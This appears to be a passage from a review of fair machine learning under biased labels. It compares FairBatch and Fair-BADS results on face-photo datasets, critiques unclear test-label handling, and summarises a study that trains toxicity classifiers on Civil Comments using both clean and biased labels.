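The UTKFace results for FairBatch given earlier come from the Fair-BADS experiments, which also cover two other sets of face photographs. FairBatch uses no trusted data. According to *FairBatch*, the paper that introduced it, the method can aim for equal opportunity, equalized odds or demographic parity. For the first two, it has to rely on the observed labels.

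All the classifiers in the table predict gender from a photograph. The sensitive attribute is race for UTKFace and FairFace, and heavy makeup for LFW-A. Each entry gives accuracy and the equal opportunity gap in percentage points, averaged over three runs. Fair-BADS has three versions, and the table shows the one with the best overall results according to the paper.

| Dataset, bias level | Ordinary training | FairBatch | Fair-BADS |
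|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, 0.2 | 84.8% / 8.8 | 80.3% / 12.3 | 85.1% / 11.6 |
| UTKFace, 0.4 | 77.0% / 29.1 | 72.1% / 29.4 | 78.7% / 30.9 |
| LFW-A, 0.2 | 88.4% / 4.1 | 88.9% / 5.1 | 90.2% / 4.2 |
| LFW-A, 0.4 | 82.1% / 19.2 | 78.0% / 18.2 | 85.9% / 5.2 |
| FairFace, 0.2 | 71.6% / 19.8 | 68.5% / 16.8 | 71.8% / 16.5 |
| FairFace, 0.4 | 65.6% / 40.2 | 62.9% / 35.7 | 66.2% / 35.0 |

FairBatch was less accurate than ordinary training in five of the six comparisons. Its gap was smaller than that of ordinary training in three comparisons and larger in the other three. On UTKFace at the lower bias level, its gap was 12.3 points with a standard deviation of 6.9, so the difference from ordinary training could easily be due to chance.

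Fair-BADS was more accurate than ordinary training in every comparison, though sometimes only slightly. It narrowed the gap in the same three comparisons as FairBatch, with by far the largest reduction on LFW-A at the higher bias level. On UTKFace, the gap grew despite the trusted data. At the lower bias level on that dataset, another version of Fair-BADS had a gap of 28.6 points, more than three times that of ordinary training.

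These figures are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't say whether the test labels were clean. The researchers probably didn't flip 40% of all test labels at random, because even a perfect classifier would then have an accuracy of only 60%, and every accuracy reported at that noise level is higher. But they could have flipped test labels in one group only. On demographic parity, which wrong test labels can't distort, FairBatch did better than ordinary training on LFW-A and FairFace but worse on UTKFace. The experiments are therefore better evidence that FairBatch is unreliable under label bias than that it makes classifiers less fair.

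Zhang, Li and colleagues don't specify their test labels either, and one of their results is puzzling. When the bias level in a version of the LFW photographs rose from 20% to 40%, CLIP's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 83.2%, and its demographic parity gap grew from 11 points to 21. Corrupted test labels could lower the accuracy but can't change the parity gap. Either the test photographs differed, or the researchers had adapted CLIP to the biased data, in which case CLIP was not an independent reference.

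A user can check a reference model by comparing its answers with carefully made labels for a random sample from each group. Each group needs its own check because a model with high overall accuracy may still make most of its errors on one group. To check a trusted dataset, other annotators could relabel a sample, if possible without knowing which group each example belongs to.

### Many biased labels and a few better ones

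If some trusted labels are available, one option is to train only on those. *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021) compares this with several ways of using both trusted and biased labels. The training data, all from Civil Comments, contained 46,232 comments with trusted labels and 878,620 with biased ones.

The clean labels were the dataset's ordinary human labels, so "clean" means only less biased. The biased labels came from neural networks trained to predict the human labels. The researchers stopped the training early, so the networks matched the human labels on 95% of comments. Such networks tend to exaggerate the association between toxicity and mentions of certain groups.

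Training on the clean labels alone gave an AUC of about 0.942, measured on clean labels. Training on clean and biased labels together without distinguishing them was no better. A network with one output for clean labels and another for biased ones, loosely similar to Parikh and colleagues' annotation styles, reached 0.947. Training on all the labels and then continuing on only the clean ones worked best, with an AUC of 0.949.

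The ranking changed on a measure of fairness that doesn't reward accuracy. It is the probability that a harmless comment mentioning a particular group gets a higher toxicity score than a harmless comment that doesn't mention it. A fair classifier would score 50%. The average over 13 groups was 67.7% after training on the clean labels alone, and every method that also used the biased labels was less fair, with averages of up to 68.2%. These differences are statistically significant but tiny compared with the 17.7 points between 50% and the result from clean labels alone.

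The benefit of continuing on clean labels also depended on how bad the other labels were. With slightly better imitations, which agreed with people on 95.5% of comments, the gain over simple mixing shrank from 0.6 to 0.1 percentage points of AUC.

These results suggest that a small trusted set can improve accuracy, but they don't show that it removes annotator bias, because the original annotators' prejudices were still in both the clean labels and the test labels. To check such a set, people who know the relevant dialects and groups could judge a sample of its comments, and the user could then compare how often each group's harmless comments were labeled toxic.
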